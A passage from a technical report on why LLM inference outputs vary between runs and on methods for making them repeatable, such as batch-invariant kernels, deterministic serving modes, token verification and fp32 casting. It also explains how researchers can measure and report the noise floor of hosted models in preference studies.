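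The method doesn't suit models that reason before they answer. The reasoning has often settled the answer before the model gives its letter, so the letter's probability may be close to 0 or 1 even if other lines of reasoning would have led to the other option. To estimate the model's overall leaning, researchers would have to sample many lines of reasoning and average the results, which brings back the variance that reading the probabilities was meant to remove.

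## Making inference deterministic and what it costs

People who run a model on their own machines can remove most of the numerical variation in its answers. They can make the model use the same sequence of arithmetic operations each time it processes a request, or make the differences between sequences so small that they rarely change a token. Users of a hosted endpoint depend on the provider to do either.

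### One request at a time

The simplest remedy is to keep the same GPU and software and send each question only after the previous reply has finished. Every batch then holds a single request, so other requests can't change the order of addition. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's control runs, texts that were run alone twice never produced a token flip.

Running requests one at a time is slower. Gond and colleagues measured 845 tokens per second from ten simultaneous requests and 931 from eleven. Output rose almost in proportion to the number of requests, so a single request would probably produce only about a tenth as many tokens per second as ten. The loss is smaller when the model answers only "A" or "B", because the GPU processes the prompt's many tokens together in prefill even for a single request.

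A study that collects one-letter answers can also use fixed batches. If the researcher always groups the same questions together and waits for each group to finish before sending the next, a server with run-to-run determinism should return the same letters every time, as long as it processes each group as a single batch.

An answer can still change on a private machine because of prefix caching, a restart that selects different kernels, or kernels with atomic adds. Nicholson's local Llama model varied even at a batch size of 1, which is a good reason to test a setup before trusting it.

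The answers may also change on another type of GPU or, as Thinking Machines point out, with another version of PyTorch, the software library they used.

### Batch-invariant kernels

Batch-invariant kernels add each request's numbers in the same order at every batch size, so the number of requests processed together does not change the result. Thinking Machines wrote such kernels for the three operations that contain reductions.

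For RMSNorm, each core processes whole rows, regardless of batch size. Some cores sit idle when the batch is small, but small batches finish quickly. A kernel could instead split every row at every batch size, which would be faster for small batches but do unnecessary work for large ones.

For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines compile one kernel configuration and use it for all shapes, with the same tile size and tensor-core instruction and no split-K. They measured a performance loss of about 20 percent against NVIDIA's cuBLAS library, with the greatest loss at very small batch sizes. Gond and colleagues found a much larger loss when they tested these kernels on an H100 with a matrix shape from Llama-3.1-8B. The batch-invariant kernel peaked at 194 trillion operations per second, 63 percent below cuBLAS's peak of 527 trillion. They attribute the difference to the lack of split-K and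 of newer hardware features. Thinking Machines describe their kernel as unoptimised, so an optimised version could lose less performance than either test found.

Attention needs more care, because a kernel that never split the stored text would be very slow on long conversations. Always splitting it into the same number of pieces, such as four, doesn't work either. If the server processes a 1,000-token prompt in one pass, each piece is 250 tokens long, and the sum for the 500th token has one boundary, at 250. If the server reaches the 500th token when only 500 tokens are stored, each piece is 125 tokens long, and the same sum has boundaries at 125, 250 and 375.

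The solution is to fix the size of the pieces and let their number vary. With a size of 256, a text of 1,000 tokens is split into three full pieces and one of 232, and the first boundary is always at 256. The server also writes new keys and values into the cache before attention starts. In the earlier example of 80 cached and 48 new tokens, the kernel then always processes 128 tokens in four blocks.

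To measure how much determinism slows inference, Thinking Machines requested 1,000 replies of 90 to 110 tokens from Qwen3-8B on one GPU. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and a deterministic version with a better attention kernel took 42. Thinking Machines attributes much of the slowdown to an attention component that vLLM had not yet optimised.

A 60 percent slowdown is expensive for a company that serves millions of users, but hardly matters to most researchers. At these speeds, 20,000 questions with replies of that length would take 14 minutes instead of 9.

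With the kernels, other requests don't affect an answer as long as the GPU type, the software and the number of GPUs stay the same. When a model runs on several GPUs, the all-reduce step must also add numbers in a fixed order. In the common ring method, where the GPUs pass subtotals around a circle, the order of addition depends on a token's position in the batch. Gond and colleagues recommend a newer NVIDIA method that adds in a consistent order. Older systems can use a tree method with fixed settings, but this slows communication.

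### Deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang

Both serving programs now offer a deterministic mode based on batch-invariant kernels. Gond and colleagues tested SGLang 0.5.3rc0 with Llama-3.1-8B on eight workloads, with all requests available from the start. The deterministic mode processed 24 to 36 percent fewer tokens per second than the standard mode.

Delays grew more when requests arrived over time:

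| Requests per second | Median delay, standard | Median delay, deterministic | 99th percentile, standard | 99th percentile, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.15 s | 4.64 s | 13.2 s | 28 s |
| 18 | 2.84 s | 10.6 s | 17.4 s | 71.1 s |

The gap widens with load, probably because a slower server reaches its capacity sooner and requests start to queue.

Zhao and colleagues found larger losses in vLLM 0.25.0, where the batch-invariant mode reduced throughput by up to 74 percent. In one test with 32 requests, a decode step took 88.4 milliseconds instead of 19.4, mostly because matrix multiplication was slower. They tested much larger models than Gond and colleagues, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-A22B, so the results don't show that vLLM's mode is less efficient than SGLang's. Both teams were also presenting competing methods, and each tested one version of software that changes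 often.

These modes apply to the whole batch. When Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests, only one of which needed a repeatable answer, SGLang's output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. A provider that offered determinism on a shared server would therefore slow down customers who hadn't asked for it.

### Keeping the batch shape fixed

A server can also make inference deterministic by using ordinary kernels and controlling the batches. Most standard kernels are position-invariant, so only the batch size has to stay constant. CoRun, a system that Zhao and colleagues built on vLLM, runs each request's prefill alone, then decodes in batches of exactly 256, filling any empty places with dummy tokens.

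Two parts of the model aren't position-invariant, so CoRun handles them separately by turning off split-KV during decode and using a fixed tree for the all-reduce. Zhao and colleagues then prove repeatability step by step. They show that prefill alone always produces the same cache and first token, and that a decode step starting from the same state with the same batch size always produces the same next state.

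CoRun's throughput was 15 to 324 percent higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode on three large models. The gains were smallest on a workload with a few very long replies. Towards the end of that test, only one request was active, so 255 of the 256 places in the fixed-size batch held dummy tokens. With a single active request, CoRun is slower than the batch-invariant mode when the batch size exceeds 64.

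The evidence for repeatability comes from 32 prompts per model, each run alone and then in a batch of 32, with replies of at most eight tokens. The chosen tokens and their log-probabilities matched exactly. Requiring the log-probabilities to match is much stricter than comparing only the tokens, which would have needed a longer test because flips are rare. The test covers only one pair of batch sizes and very short texts.

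This guarantee has the same limits as the guarantee from batch-invariant kernels. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes in hardware, kernel versions, number formats and the number of GPUs that share the model.

### Checking tokens and recomputing them

LLM-42, which Gond and colleagues built on SGLang, generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels and checks them afterwards. Suppose it checks four tokens at a time. The first comes from prefill, which LLM-42 runs without mixing in other requests, so it is already repeatable. The server then decodes three more in ordinary batches. A checking pass feeds all four through the model together and computes which token should follow each. If the first decoded token matches the check but the second doesn't, LLM-42 keeps the first, replaces the second, discards the third and resumes decoding from the replacement.

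The checking pass always processes the same number of tokens, so position-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order each time. The checking pass also overwrites the stored keys and values with its own, because rounding differences in the cache could otherwise affect later tokens even if every checked token had matched.

The overhead depends on how many tokens each check covers. Short checks use the GPU inefficiently, but long ones leave more tokens to recompute after a mismatch. In one test, LLM-42 recomputed about 7 percent of tokens with checks of 32 tokens and 46 percent with checks of 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check short stretches from several requests together.

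LLM-42's main advantage is that it runs its checks only on requests that need repeatable answers. In the test with eleven requests, it produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 415 for SGLang's deterministic mode.

Published results conflict on how fast LLM-42 is when every request needs a repeatable answer, as in a preference study. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads, but Zhao and colleagues found it slower than both CoRun and batch-invariant kernels. Much of the difference may come from how many tokens had to be discarded and recomputed. On the same collection of conversations, with 64-token checks, Gond and colleagues recomputed 0.3 percent of tokens for Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Zhao and colleagues discarded 18 percent for Qwen3-8B. The share reached 45 percent for the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, nearly twice that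 of a dense model of similar size. Zhao and colleagues suggest that changes in expert routing are the reason.

Most of these checks find nothing wrong, so MarginGate, by Chu and colleagues, checks a token only if the logit gap is below a threshold. It made all test replies repeatable while checking 18.6 percent of steps for Llama-3.1-8B and 15.1 percent for Qwen2.5-14B. This roughly halved the delay that LLM-42 adds. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B needed checks at 49.5 percent of steps.

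When a check finds a mismatch, MarginGate replaces the token and its cache entry but leaves earlier entries unchanged. Chu and colleagues justify this by their finding that differences in the cache don't grow before a flip, but those differences are not zero. If the checking pass reads the existing cache, its choice between nearly tied tokens could still depend on earlier batches.

The threshold is a second weakness, because it is only the smallest one that worked on a set of test questions, and another prompt could produce a flip at a larger gap. In one of the models that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained, a single flip raised the required threshold from 0.75 to 1, which increased the share of steps to check from about 8 to 10 percent. They also found that the typical disturbance in fp16 was almost the same on two types of GPU, but the largest was 0.086 on one and 0.133 on the other.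 A threshold that worked on one machine may therefore fail on another.

Neither LLM-42 nor CoRun helps much in a study where the model answers with a single letter, because the letter comes from prefill, which both systems run one request at a time. LLM-42 also can't share a prefix cache between requests, so it would process a long common instruction again for every question.

### Higher precision

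When the whole model runs in fp32, the order of addition can still change, but the resulting differences are tiny. Unlike batch-invariant kernels, fp32 also helps when the type or number of GPUs changes. Yuan and colleagues estimate that it doubles both memory use and running time compared with bf16.

Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in bf16 and converts them to fp32 one layer at a time, just before each matrix multiplication. The conversion adds no error, since fp32 can represent every bf16 value exactly. A 7-billion-parameter model needs about 28 GB for its weights in fp32 but 14 GB in bf16. In total, LayerCast used 34 percent less memory than full fp32. It still does all the arithmetic in fp32, so it doesn't reduce computation.

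With LayerCast, some of one reasoning model's MATH500 replies (fewer than 3.4 percent) still diverged between settings, so higher precision does not guarantee that long replies will match.

For one-letter answers, the remaining risk is negligible in most studies. In the earlier example of letter gaps spread evenly between 0 and 2, the fp32 disturbance that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured would flip about three letters in a million. They measured it in one small model, but a disturbance a hundred times larger would still flip only about three letters in 10,000.

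Higher precision alone doesn't make random samples repeatable. Yuan and colleagues also ran a reasoning model 64 times per question at a temperature of 0.7, in six combinations of batch size and GPU count. Across these settings, the standard deviation of its average AIME'24 accuracy was 0.74 points in fp32 and 0.37 in bf16. They attribute the higher fp32 figure to the small number of questions. Different random draws probably contributed too, because changing the order of computation can alter which random numbers a request receives, even with a fixed seed.

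Researchers who follow the advice to sample at temperature 1 can still make a whole set of samples repeatable if the logits are deterministic and the software ties the random numbers to each request. CoRun keeps a separate random-number generator for each request. SGLang calculates the noise from the request's seed, so the same logits and seed always give the same token. With either method, the samples in a set can still differ from one another.

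### The same order on any number of GPUs

Batch-invariant kernels alone don't make answers independent of the number of GPUs. Zhang and colleagues designed kernels that do, which Zhao and colleagues describe as arranging all the additions, within and between GPUs, in one fixed binary tree.

The three-digit example from before shows how this works. The numbers are 1230, 4, 4 and 4, and the tree is

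$$(1230 + 4) + (4 + 4)$$

The left bracket rounds to 1230 and the right one gives 8, so the total rounds to 1240. One GPU can compute the whole tree. With two GPUs, each computes one bracket. With four, each starts with one number, and the GPUs combine the numbers in pairs. The answer is 1240 in all three cases.

With a fixed tree, the software can no longer choose the fastest grouping for each setup. The tree also controls only the additions that the software arranges, not the rounding inside tensor cores, so the same tree can still give different results on an A100 and an H100.

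### Training the model to avoid near-ties

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to change the model instead of the server. If training widens the gap between the top two tokens, fewer steps are close enough to flip, and the server can go on using its fastest kernels. They added a penalty to the usual training objective,

$$L = L_{\text{usual}} + \lambda \max(0,\; m - g)$$

where $g$ is the logit gap, $m$ is the gap they want and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A step with a gap above $m$ incurs no penalty. They measured the disturbance first and set $m$ to twice its 99.9th percentile, by the same reasoning as the safe limit of $2\varepsilon$ described earlier.

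The penalty applies to the two tokens the model ranks highest, even if both are wrong. An earlier version was meant to raise the correct token above its best competitor, but it often moved a token from third or seventh place to just below the leader, which created new near-ties.

They trained versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with different margins:

| Margin $m$ | Token flips | Largest gap at a flip | Correct answers |
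|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 197 | 0.500 | 35.9% |
| 0.375 | 177 | 0.625 | 34.7% |
| 0.75 | 139 | 0.875 | 33.5% |
| 1.5 | 128 | 0.625 | 33.1% |

With the largest margin, the share of replies that diverged between a single run and a batch of 32 fell from 53.8 to 38.1 percent. Accuracy fell by 2.9 points, the only statistically significant loss of the three. The remaining flips were no easier to prevent, because their median gap was 0.125 in every version and the largest gap at a flip grew.

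Training can't guarantee repeatable outputs because it doesn't affect the rounding. The 99.9th percentile of the disturbance from rounding was the same before and after training. The penalty discourages small gaps but doesn't rule them out, and the usual training objective favors small gaps wherever two continuations are about equally good. Forcing wide gaps everywhere soon damages the model. In another version, a margin of 3 raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 39.5 percent. Training also covers only a sample of prompts, and a new prompt can produce a gap of any size. The model trained on GSM8K was slightly less repeatable on a programming benchmark than before training.

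A more basic objection to using the method in preference research is that it turns near-ties into firm answers, which changes the preferences the researcher wants to measure. A company might use it to make its own product's replies more consistent, but a study of an existing model can't use it.

### What a repeatable answer doesn't settle

With a deterministic server, a researcher can be sure that a changed answer comes from a change in the prompt, the model or the setup. This helps when comparing a model before and after an update, or when looking for a bug. But determinism only makes the server do the arithmetic in the same way each time, and when two options are nearly tied, that way is no more likely to be right than another that would favor the other option.

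Suppose exact arithmetic would put "A" ahead of "B" by 0.01 logits. Rounding on one type of GPU adds 0.02 to the gap, so the model answers "A". Rounding on another type subtracts 0.03, so it answers "B". Each server can be deterministic and repeat its own answer a thousand times. Even the exact result would mean very little, since a gap of 0.01 corresponds to a preference of 50.25% to 49.75%.

A repeatable answer can still be arbitrary, as when two tokens tie exactly, which is fairly common in bf16. According to Gond and colleagues, SGLang breaks such ties by picking the token that comes first in the vocabulary. If "A" comes before "B", every exact tie between them becomes "A". Repeating the question won't reveal this, but swapping the options will, because the model answers "A" in both orders.

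Test-retest agreement on a deterministic server is 100 percent no matter how many near-ties a study contains, so it no longer helps identify them. Researchers can still find near-ties by reading the logit gaps, or by repeating the questions on another type of GPU and seeing which answers change.

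## Measuring and reporting the noise floor of a hosted model

The noise floor is the variation that remains when nothing the researcher controls has changed. Researchers who use a model through a provider's API can't choose the kernels or switch on a deterministic mode, but they can measure the noise floor by sending the same questions again and counting how many answers change. A difference between two prompts or two models is worth interpreting only if it is clearly larger than the noise floor.

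### What providers promise

Anthropic warns in its API documentation that "even with temperature of 0.0, the results will not be fully deterministic". Didenko and colleagues quote a fuller version of this warning, which adds that identical inputs may produce different outputs across calls. They also note that hosted endpoints do not currently guarantee determinism.

OpenAI offers two partial aids: the seed, a number that fixes the random draws, and the system fingerprint, a code in each reply that identifies the configuration of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide promises "(mostly) deterministic" outputs to users who keep the seed and all other parameters the same. According to OpenAI's *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, the fingerprint changes when the company updates the numerical configuration of its servers, which may happen a few times a year. OpenAI adds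 that there is a small chance of a different reply even when the parameters and fingerprint match. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, calls such variation "not uncommon" in its *reproducible output* guide.

At temperature zero, the seed should make little difference. The fingerprint is more useful because a new one indicates a change on OpenAI's side. But two requests with the same fingerprint can still run in batches of different sizes, so a matching fingerprint doesn't rule out rounding differences. OpenAI may also be phasing out the seed, since a user in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reports that it is marked as deprecated in OpenAI's Chat Completions interface.

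### Models that refuse a temperature

Some newer models no longer accept a temperature setting. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 have dropped it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* says that a request to Sonnet 5.5 that includes a temperature returns an error. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) give the same warning for code that moves from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5.

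These models presumably draw their tokens at random, so repeated answers would differ even with exact arithmetic. Rounding adds little to that variation, so their noise floor is mostly sampling noise. A researcher should therefore ask each question several times to estimate the probability of each choice.

Researchers may also be unable to get an immediate one-letter answer. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the model always reasons before it replies. The effort setting controls how much it reasons, and defaults to medium, whereas the default for Opus 5 was high. Changing only the model's name in an old script can therefore change the amount of reasoning too. Setting the effort explicitly avoids the change in default, but Anthropic warns that Opus 5.5 tends to think more than Opus 5 at the same setting.

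### Settings that never reach the model

Even when a model accepts a temperature of zero, the researcher's software may not send it. Tamba examined aisev, an open-source tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute in which one model grades another's replies as pass or fail. The tool called its grader without a temperature or a seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0. Some replies near the pass mark received different verdicts in identical runs, and disagreement on a single item reached about 50 percent over 20 runs.

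Tamba also tested whether setting the temperature to zero would stop the flips, using 690 calls to models from two providers. It reduced the flips but didn't eliminate them. One or two of seven items still changed even with top_k set to 1, which limits the choice to the single most probable token. All seven were already known to be borderline, so the result doesn't show how often an ordinary item would change.

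The temperature setting can also fail to reach the model. Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) describes a bug in the company's software for calling Claude models. The code treated a temperature of 0 as an empty field, so the model ran at a default near 1. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, its gateway ignores a temperature set for Claude Sonnet 5 instead of rejecting the request, so the user gets no error message.

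A researcher can catch most of these problems by saving each request exactly as sent and by asking the model for a brief story ten times at temperature 1 and ten times at temperature 0. The stories should differ within the first sentence or two at temperature 1, while most should share a long opening at temperature 0. If the two sets look equally varied, the temperature setting isn't working.

### Repeating part of the study

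The most direct way to measure the noise floor is to repeat a random subset of the study's own requests. Because the subset is random, its test-retest agreement estimates that of the whole study, and researchers can convert it into an error for the win rate with the formula given earlier. Questions that look like near-ties are also worth repeating, but as a separate group, because adding them to the random subset would make the study look noisier than it is.

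If the true agreement between two runs is $R$, an estimate from $m$ repeated questions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{m}}$$

An agreement rate of 95 percent measured on 200 questions has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. With 50 questions, the standard error is 3.1 points. If none of 200 answers changes, the true rate of change could still be as high as 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

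With more than two repeats, the natural measure is the share of pairs of replies that agree. If a question gets the same answer in $k$ of $K$ replies and the other answer in the rest, that share is

$$\frac{k(k-1) + (K-k)(K-k-1)}{K(K-1)}$$

If a model answers a question six times and the replies split five to one, 10 of the 15 pairs of replies match, so the agreement is 0.67. Researchers can average this figure over all the repeated questions and compare the result with other studies, even those that used a different number of repeats.

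Repeats should be spread out over time, because requests sent in the same minute may go through the same sequence of arithmetic operations. A sensible plan is to send two copies of each request within an hour, then further pairs at other times of day and on other days, including a weekend. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), a study of models as safety judges, found that the judges' votes changed between runs at temperature zero, and it recommends repeating and averaging. Averaging helps more if the repeats are run under different server loads.

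*Safer or Luckier?* also points out that a changed vote indicates the judge considered the two options about equally safe, so it may not be a defect. For the same reason, a preference study should record which answers changed as well as how many.

A study that compares two conditions, such as two wordings, should interleave their requests in random order. A researcher who runs one wording in the morning and the other in the evening can't tell the effect of the wording from that of server load. Within each condition, the repeated requests must match exactly, including the order of the options and any date in the prompt.

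Researchers should save the full text of every reply as well as the choice their program extracted from it, so that they can later tell a changed answer from an extraction error. They should also save the metadata returned with the text. Anthropic's *Create a Message* reference shows a sample reply with the model's name, the reason it stopped, the service tier, the speed mode, the region and the number of prompt tokens read from a cache. Researchers need the cache figure because reusing a stored prompt can change the rounding. The sample contains nothing like OpenAI's fingerprint, so researchers might not be able to detect a change in Anthropic's serving software from the log.

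### Rounding or a changed model?

Repeats over several weeks can show whether the model has changed. In this invented example, a researcher asks each of three questions four times a week for four weeks.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | A A A A | A A A A | A A A A | A A A A |
| Question 2 | A B A A | B A A B | A A B A | A B B A |
| Question 3 | A A A A | A A A A | B B B B | B B B B |

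Question 2 looks like a near-tie, because its answer varies within every week. Question 3 always gets the same answer until some point between weeks 2 and 4, and always gets the opposite answer afterwards, so something probably changed on the provider's side.

The same comparison works for averages. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model picks "A" on question $i$ in the first period and $q_i$ the probability in the second. If replies are independent, two replies from the first period disagree with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, two from the second with probability $2q_i(1-q_i)$, and one from each with probability $p_i(1-q_i) + q_i(1-p_i)$. Subtracting the average of the first two from the last leaves $(p_i - q_i)^2$. Over all the questions,

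$$D_{\text{across}} - \frac{D_{\text{first}} + D_{\text{second}}}{2} = \text{average of } (p_i - q_i)^2$$

where each $D$ is the share of pairs that disagree. If 3 percent of pairs disagree within each period and 8 percent disagree across them, the difference of 5 points is what would result if 5 percent of the questions had switched completely. The pairs within a period should come from different hours. Replies sent a minute apart agree too often, which would make an ordinary change in load look like a changed model.

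A lasting change can still come from rounding, for example if the provider moves the model to another type of GPU. The size of the change helps to distinguish rounding from other causes, because rounding usually flips a one-letter answer only when the two letters are nearly tied. Some OpenAI interfaces can return the log-probabilities of the chosen token and a few alternatives. If the probability of "A" falls from 95 to 20 percent, rounding is a very unlikely cause. Where the API doesn't provide probabilities, researchers can include some questions with an overwhelmingly likely answer. If the model's answers to those questions change, the cause is probably not rounding.

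This test is weaker if the model reasons before answering, since one changed token can lead to a different argument. It then helps to look at where the texts diverge. Replies that differ only because of rounding usually share a long opening, so if nearly all replies now differ within the first few words, a new model or a changed prompt is a more likely cause than rounding.

Providers announce some of these changes. In a release note dated November 3, 2026, Anthropic said that text from Claude Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 carries a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies text as machine-made. Many watermarks favour some tokens over others, which could change a reply for reasons unrelated to rounding. Anthropic didn't explain in the notes how its watermark works, but said that Sonnet 4.6 text might not carry it if the request sets a non-default temperature. A study that used Sonnet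 4.6 at its default temperature before and after that date should mention the watermark, even if it turns out not to have affected the choices.

Faults in the serving system can also change replies, and Anthropic published a postmortem on such faults in September 2025. A fault might shift repeated measurements until the provider fixes it. A researcher who measures only twice could easily mistake the shift for random noise or a new model.

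Long intervals between repeats also increase the risk that the model will no longer be available. On its *Model deprecations* page, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. It announced on September 30, 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30.

### Background temperature

Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, propose expressing a service's noise as a single temperature. Their idea is that a real server set to zero behaves roughly like a perfectly repeatable server set slightly above zero. If $I$ stands for everything about the serving environment, such as load, hardware and kernels, and $T_n(I)$ is the temperature at which the ideal server would vary as much, the background temperature is the average over environments:

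$$T_{\text{bg}} = \mathbb{E}_I\,[\,T_n(I)\,]$$

Nobody has an ideal copy of a commercial model, so Messina and Scotta use a different model, running on a stable local machine, as a reference. They tested OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano, hosted on Azure, with the first 200 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. They asked each question 100 times at temperature zero, limited replies to 32 tokens, and recorded, for each question, the share of replies that matched the most common text.

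They then asked SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, the same questions 32 times at each of many temperatures between 0 and 1. For each temperature, they compared the two sets of shares using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

| Temperature of SmolLM3-3B | Distance from gpt-4.1-nano at zero |
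|---|---|
| 0 | 0.870 |
| 0.03 | 0.265 |
| 0.05 | 0.120 |
| 0.07 | 0.290 |
| 0.10 | 0.415 |
| 1.00 | 1.000 |

The best match is at 0.05, which is the estimated background temperature. In the first row, SmolLM3-3B gave 32 identical replies to every question at temperature zero, so the distance of 0.870 means gpt-4.1-nano gave at least two different texts on 87 percent of the questions.

Messina and Scotta repeated the matching with a second reference, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and tested three more hosted models on the first 30 questions.

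| Hosted model | Estimate with SmolLM3 | Estimate with Llama | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| gemini-2.0-flash | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.065 |
| grok-3-mini | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| claude-sonnet-4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated temperature for gpt-4.1-nano doubles from 0.05 to 0.10 when the reference model changes. A token that trails the leader by 0.25 logits would be chosen 0.7 percent of the time at the lower temperature and 7.6 percent at the higher one. Messina and Scotta explain that some models are more sensitive to temperature than others, and recommend averaging over many references. Averaging makes the estimate less dependent on any single reference, but it still depends on which models are included.

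The unequal numbers of runs may also inflate the estimates. If every reply had a 1 percent chance of departing from the usual text, 32 replies would all match 72 percent of the time, but 100 replies would all match 37 percent of the time. A hosted model with 100 runs therefore looks noisier than an equally noisy reference with 32. The zero for claude-sonnet-4 doesn't establish that the service is deterministic. Each of the 30 questions got the same short reply on every run, but with so few questions, as many as a tenth of similar ones could still vary.

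The more basic weakness of background temperature is that sampling gives each request its own random draw, while requests under a steady load may share the same rounding error. Two services could therefore have the same background temperature even if answers changed independently on one and all together on the other. A win rate measured on the second would be much less reliable.

Background temperature also can't serve as an error bar. Messina and Scotta suggest that one model's small lead over another may be noise if the background temperature exceeds it, but a temperature of 0.075 can't be compared with a lead of two percentage points because they are in different units. The measure is most useful for comparing two hosts or server settings with the same prompts and reference. For a preference study, test-retest agreement on the choices is easier to interpret.

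### What to report

A reader can judge the noise floor of a study with a hosted model if its methods section gives:

- the exact model identifier, the host, and the dates and times of the calls
- every setting in the requests, including those left at their defaults, and whether the host accepted the temperature
- the full prompt, the handling of option order, and the method of extracting choices
- how many requests the researchers repeated, how they selected them, and how they spaced the repeats
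- agreement on the choice, both within an hour and across days, and agreement on the text if replies are longer than a letter
- the number of questions that account for the changed answers
- the error in the win rate from run-to-run changes, next to the error from the choice of questions
- any change of fingerprint, or any change the provider announced during the study

Tamba recommends that evaluation tools report disagreement between a grader's runs alongside the scores. Publishing the raw replies would let others recalculate these figures.

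The following specimen shows how short such a statement can be. Its model, dates and numbers are all invented.

The study put 500 forced-choice items to Model X (version 2026-03-01) in both option orders, through the developer's API, from May 4 to 15, 2026. All 1,000 requests set the temperature to 0 and asked for a single letter, and a test with short stories confirmed that the setting worked. The study sent a random 200 of these requests eight more times each, twice within an hour in each of four sessions on different days. Replies to the same request agreed in 99.0 percent of pairs within a session and 97.0 percent across sessions. Replies changed for only 11 of the 200 requests. Option P's win rate was 56 percent, with a standard error of 1.9 points over items. Run-to-run changes alone would give an error of 0.4 points if requests changed independently. Two further repeats three weeks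 later agreed with the earlier replies in 96.9 percent of pairs, which gives no sign that the model had changed.
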